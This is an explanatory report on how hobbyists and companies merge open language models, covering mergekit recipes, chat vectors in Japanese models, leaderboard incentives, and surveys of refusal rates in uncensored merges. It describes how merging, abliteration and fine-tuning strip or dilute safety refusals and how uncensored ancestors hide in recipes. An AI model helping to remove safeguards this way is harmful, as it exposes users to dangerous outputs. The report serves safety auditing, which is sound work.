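Anyone can download a few related models, merge them on an ordinary computer and publish the result. Ma, Shi and colleagues put the number of merges on public hubs in the tens of thousands. Japanese companies, some with public funding, also add chat vectors to models they release. Builders mostly publish ability scores. Two surveys from 2025 measured refusals in community models, but they concentrated on models that looked uncensored, so they don't show how often an ordinary merge refuses harmful requests.

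### From model hub to finished merge

Most builders start at Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, and look for two or more models with the same base. Mencattini and colleagues picked 27 models there for their search experiments, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. The builder then writes a recipe, the short text file that mergekit reads. According to the program's GitHub page, a single command runs the merge and needs only the recipe and the name of an output folder. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) reports that mergekit now includes evolutionary search, so hobbyists can search for coefficients too.

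The builder usually chats with the merged model or runs a few benchmarks, then uploads the weights with a descriptive page called a model card. Many cards include the full recipe. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) read the cards and settings files of thousands of uncensored models and found 744 made by merging. The builders used mergekit for at least 538 of these. Spherical interpolation was the most common method, followed by DARE-TIES and Model Stock, a form of averaging.

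Some failures of merged models appear only when people use them. One hobbyist on Hugging Face kept merging earlier merges until the resulting models stopped producing an end-of-text token, without which a model keeps writing until the software cuts it off. The parent models had used different tokens to mark the end of a text. The hobbyist thinks that merging spread the probability among these tokens until none was likely to appear.

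### A recipe line by line

Hugging Face's *UwU 1* is a TIES merge of two descendants of Qwen2.5 32B: EVA, a community model for role-play and stories, and a preview of QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model.

| Line in the recipe | What it does |
|---|---|
| `merge_method: ties` | Selects trimming, sign election and merging |
| `base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-32B` | Names the weights to subtract from each parent and add back at the end |
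| `model: EVA-UNIT-01/EVA-Qwen2.5-32B-v0.2` | Names the first parent |
| `density: 1` and `weight: 1` | Keeps all of EVA's delta, with a coefficient of 1 |
| `model: Qwen/QwQ-32B-Preview` | Names the second parent |
| `density: 0.7` and `weight: 0.3` | Removes the smallest 30% of QwQ's entries and gives the rest a coefficient of 0.3 |
| `normalize: true` | Divides each result by the coefficients of the entries that survived |
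| `int8_mask: true` | Saves memory by storing the record of surviving entries compactly |
| `dtype: float16` | Stores each weight in 16 bits, so 32.8 billion weights take about 66 GB |

A reader might expect the result to be EVA plus QwQ at 30% strength. Normalisation and sign election make it quite different, as these invented entries show:

| EVA's entry | QwQ's entry | Merged entry | Plain sum with the same coefficients |
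|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +1.23 | +1.6 |
| +1 | −2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| +1 | −4 | −4 | −0.2 |

Where the signs agree, an EVA entry of 1 and a QwQ entry of 2 merge to (1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) / 1.3, or 1.23. Where they conflict, QwQ's entry replaces EVA's only if its magnitude is more than 3.3 times as large. QwQ's entry then keeps its full size, because the coefficient of 0.3 cancels out.

### Chat vectors in released models

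The simplest community merge follows the original chat vector formula exactly. A builder on Hugging Face subtracted Mistral 7B's base weights from those of a Mistral chat model and added the difference to StableLM Gamma 7B, a version of Mistral continually pretrained on Japanese.

Japanese-Starling-ChatV-7B adds a chat vector from Starling, an English chat model, to chatntq-ja-7b. According to Hugging Face's *Japanese Starling ChatV 7B exl2*, the model card for a compressed copy, chatntq-ja-7b also descends from Mistral 7B. It could already chat in Japanese, so this merge is closer to the Chinese-Alpaca experiment than to the Chinese-LLaMA one. The card reports no safety results.

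A developer called umiyuki then used an evolutionary search to merge the model with three other Japanese models into Umievo-itr012-Gleipnir-7B. The hosting company Featherless lists the parents in *Umievo-itr012-Gleipnir-7B* (2024), including umiyuki's earlier merge, *Japanese-Chat-Umievo-itr004-7b*. The merge was linear, meaning a weighted average of the parents, so a chat vector present in only one parent is scaled down to that parent's share of the average. Featherless gives one test result, 3.91 out of 5 on ELYZA-tasks-100, a set of Japanese instructions, graded by Llama 3 70B.

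Another builder used DARE-TIES to combine a role-play version of Starling-ChatV with a second chat-vector model and an English model. Featherless' *StarAntler-RP-WestLake-chatvector* describes the result as a model for sexually explicit role-play and reports an ELYZA score of 3.16. Neither score measures how the models respond to dangerous requests.

One experiment tried to improve the Japanese of Llama 3's 70B chat model by applying a difference computed from the 8B chat model (Featherless' *Llama-3-70B-japanese-suzume-vector-v0.1*, 2024). The two models' matrices have different sizes, so the builder must have converted the vector somehow. The theory of shared bases gives no reason to expect that the converted entries would correspond to the right weights.

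Companies use chat vectors on a larger scale. ABEJA, a Tokyo company, continually pretrained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on about 100 billion tokens of mixed Japanese and English, then added a chat vector to improve instruction following. In *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習*, Otani, Hattori and colleagues (2025) report that the 32B model scored 4.37 on ELYZA-tasks-100 and 8.294 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench. Its overall benchmark results beat those of Qwen's own 72B chat model.

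The ABEJA models sometimes mixed Chinese into their answers. Otani and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the chat vector or the data Qwen was originally trained on. The Chinese-LLaMA merge had a similar problem with answering in English, which halving the chat vector solved. Testing the ABEJA models with smaller chat-vector coefficients might show which explanation is right.

ABEJA's method also risks applying the chat training twice. For the 7B model, ABEJA computed the chat vector by subtracting Qwen's base model from its chat model (Featherless' *ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1*). The Japanese training had started from that same chat model, so the merged model contains the vector twice if ABEJA added it at full strength. The Japanese training may have weakened some of the chat behaviour, in which case adding the vector again would partly restore it.

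ABEJA later added a chat vector from QwQ 32B to its Japanese 32B model and trained the result further to reason in Japanese (Featherless' *ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025)). The work was part of a project run by NEDO, a Japanese state agency, which reports a Japanese MT-Bench score of 8.669 against a target of 8.278. Another company, rinna, built a 32B Japanese model by adding a chat vector and then applying preference training (Featherless' *qwen2.5-bakeneko-32b-instruct* (2025)). Training after a merge can strengthen or weaken refusal, so laboratory results for merges without further training may not apply to these models.

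Song and Utiyama developed OptiMer at NICT, Japan's national communications research institute. Their main tests didn't measure refusal, and the ability scores and rankings that NEDO highlights for ABEJA don't either.

### What the leaderboard rewarded

Hobbyists had a strong incentive to raise ability scores. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on TruthfulQA and five tests of science, common sense, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. By early 2024, merges dominated the leaderboard. One TIES merge from 23 January 2024 averaged 73.65 (Featherless, *West-Dare-7B*, 2024). Later that month, a DARE merge by Yu and colleagues ranked first among 7B models with an average of 75.49.

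None of the six tests measured refusal. Hugging Face had a separate Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard, described in *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness*, but a model's position there did not affect its main ranking.

Builders often merged the current top-scoring models to make the next ones. Collectively, this resembled the evolutionary searches described earlier, with the leaderboard average as the objective. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which covers the first leaderboard, has about 7,260 entries in its main table. With that many entries, luck probably explains much of the success of some top scorers.

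Selecting merges by leaderboard score can weaken refusal just by ignoring it, even without favouring uncensored models. The uncensored Qwen merge by Ma, Shi and colleagues kept its ability scores, so it could have ranked near the original chat model on the leaderboard.

Some builders want fewer refusals. Featherless' *WestLake_Noromaid_OpenHermes_neural-chatv0.1* (2024) describes a merge that used preference data to "slightly uncensor" the model. Hugging Face's *MN Starlight Sylph 12B* warns users that the model "has not been decensored" and may refuse requests, which suggests that its builder sees this as a defect.

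Hugging Face replaced the first Open LLM Leaderboard with a harder version in mid-2024 and retired that version in March 2025. In a post, Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw pointed users to community-run leaderboards and to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Fourrier, who worked on the Open LLM Leaderboard, says it evaluated 11,000 models in two years. It is less clear how many were merges, but the 2025 study *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* gives a rough idea. It classed about 60% of 2,934 leaderboard models as fine-tuned or merged, and 81 of the 143 models in a smaller experiment were merges.

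### What the surveys measured

Lin, Li and colleagues collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". Using data from July 2025, their software classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. This broad count includes the original Mistral 7B base model, which had no safety training to remove, and about three quarters of the models are compressed copies. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

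The team then gave a random sample 55 harmful prompts each and searched the responses for 227 typical refusal phrases. Uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts without such a phrase, compared with 23% for models classified as censored. The results differed sharply by how builders had made the uncensored model:

| How builders made the model | Harmful prompts answered | Answered by the models it came from |
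|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Abliteration | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration removed refusals, whereas merged models mostly inherited their parents' tendency to refuse or answer. For example, Konstanta-7B answered 32 of the 55 prompts. One parent, which has "Evil" in its name, answered 47, and the other, a milder model, answered 26.

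The phrase search may miscount refusals. GPT-4 gave Konstanta's responses an average harm score of 4.65 out of 5. If the model had really refused 23 prompts, and each refusal scored the minimum of 1, the average over all 55 could not exceed 3.33. Either the harm score leaves out the refusals, or some responses contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories with a similar keyword search in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may not have been uncensored. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements of compliance on 99.7% of a sample, so these compliance rates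 are probably more reliable than the phrase counts.

The most compliant of the 20 models was XortronCriminalComputingConfig, a merge whose parents included BlackSheep-24B. BlackSheep, which was also tested, refused more often. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make an uncensored model even less safe. That may be true, but the test did not compare the merge with all of its parents, so another parent could have been even more compliant.

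These surveys can't show how common unsafe merges are, because they were searches for uncensored models. Lin, Li and colleagues set out to sample only 12 models for each way of making uncensored models, and every merge in their sample had already been classified as uncensored. They also didn't vary the coefficients. The evidence that harmful responses rise with an uncensored parent's coefficient comes from laboratory merges, which had one added delta and a known starting point. Community merges probably behave similarly, but many have several parents and some were trained further after merging.

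It is even harder to establish how widely people use uncensored models. WYSU (2026) points out that the models run on users' own computers, where developers can't monitor them. Download counts give some sense of scale. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen chat model.

### How an uncensored ancestor gets into a recipe

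A recipe lists a merge's parent models but not the models those were made from. Vortex5's *ChaosRose-24B / mergekit_config.yml*, for example, lists three parents, including ChaosFlowerRP-24B, an earlier model from the same builder. To find out what went into ChaosFlowerRP, a user has to look up its card, and then the cards of its parents.

Suppose a builder uses plain averaging to make model A with a 40% share of an uncensored model, and someone else uses it to make model B with a 50% share of A. The uncensored model then has a share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% in B, although B's recipe doesn't list it. If B's other parent also has a 40% share of the same uncensored model, the total is 20% + 20% = 40%, so merging related models doesn't necessarily dilute an ancestor.

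Even the coefficients listed for a merge's parents can misstate their shares. ChaosRose is a DARE-TIES merge with coefficients of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, which look like percentages. The first parent is also the base for the subtraction, so its delta is zero and the sign election ignores it. With normalisation on, the other two parents count equally wherever their changes agree. Either can contribute its change at full size or slightly more where it acts alone. In Hugging Face's *mergekit config*, a TIES recipe built the same way, a parent with a coefficient of 0.1 has a share of 0.1 / 0.35, or 29%, wherever it agrees with the one other active parent. A builder who adds a little of an uncensored model this way may get far more of it than intended.

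Uncensored models are common enough among public fine-tunes to turn up in a general collection. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* used 12 public versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one labelled "abliterated" and another "Unhinged". A random choice of four from that pool has a 58% chance of including at least one of the two, and a random choice of six has a 77% chance. Users can recognise these two models by their names, but may not be able to tell that a merge contains them once it is published under a new name.

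In tests by Lin, Li and colleagues, searching model names and descriptions for suspicious words classified only 74% of models correctly. Their own software reached 99% by also using family connections. It builds a graph that links each model to its parents and training data, then uses information about those neighbours to classify models with incomplete cards. One model's card didn't mention safety, but the model could be identified from a dataset of toxic examples listed on the card. The 99% figure measures agreement with labels based mostly on developers' descriptions, so it doesn't show how accurately the software predicts behaviour.

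Labels can also mislead in the other direction. The sample code for Sakana AI's *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B*, a relative of the mathematics merge described earlier, includes a system prompt that calls the assistant "uncensored". The prompt is an instruction to the model and reveals little about its weights.

Research on model ancestry can also omit parent models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge to avoid counting the merge several times, so it leaves out an uncensored parent if another parent has more downloads. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators used each model's card, code repository or paper to record what it was derived from, so they could only record what the developers had disclosed.

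Testing the finished model is easier than tracing all the models that went into it. A builder needs little computing power to test one model on a set of 55 harmful prompts like the set Lin, Li and colleagues used.
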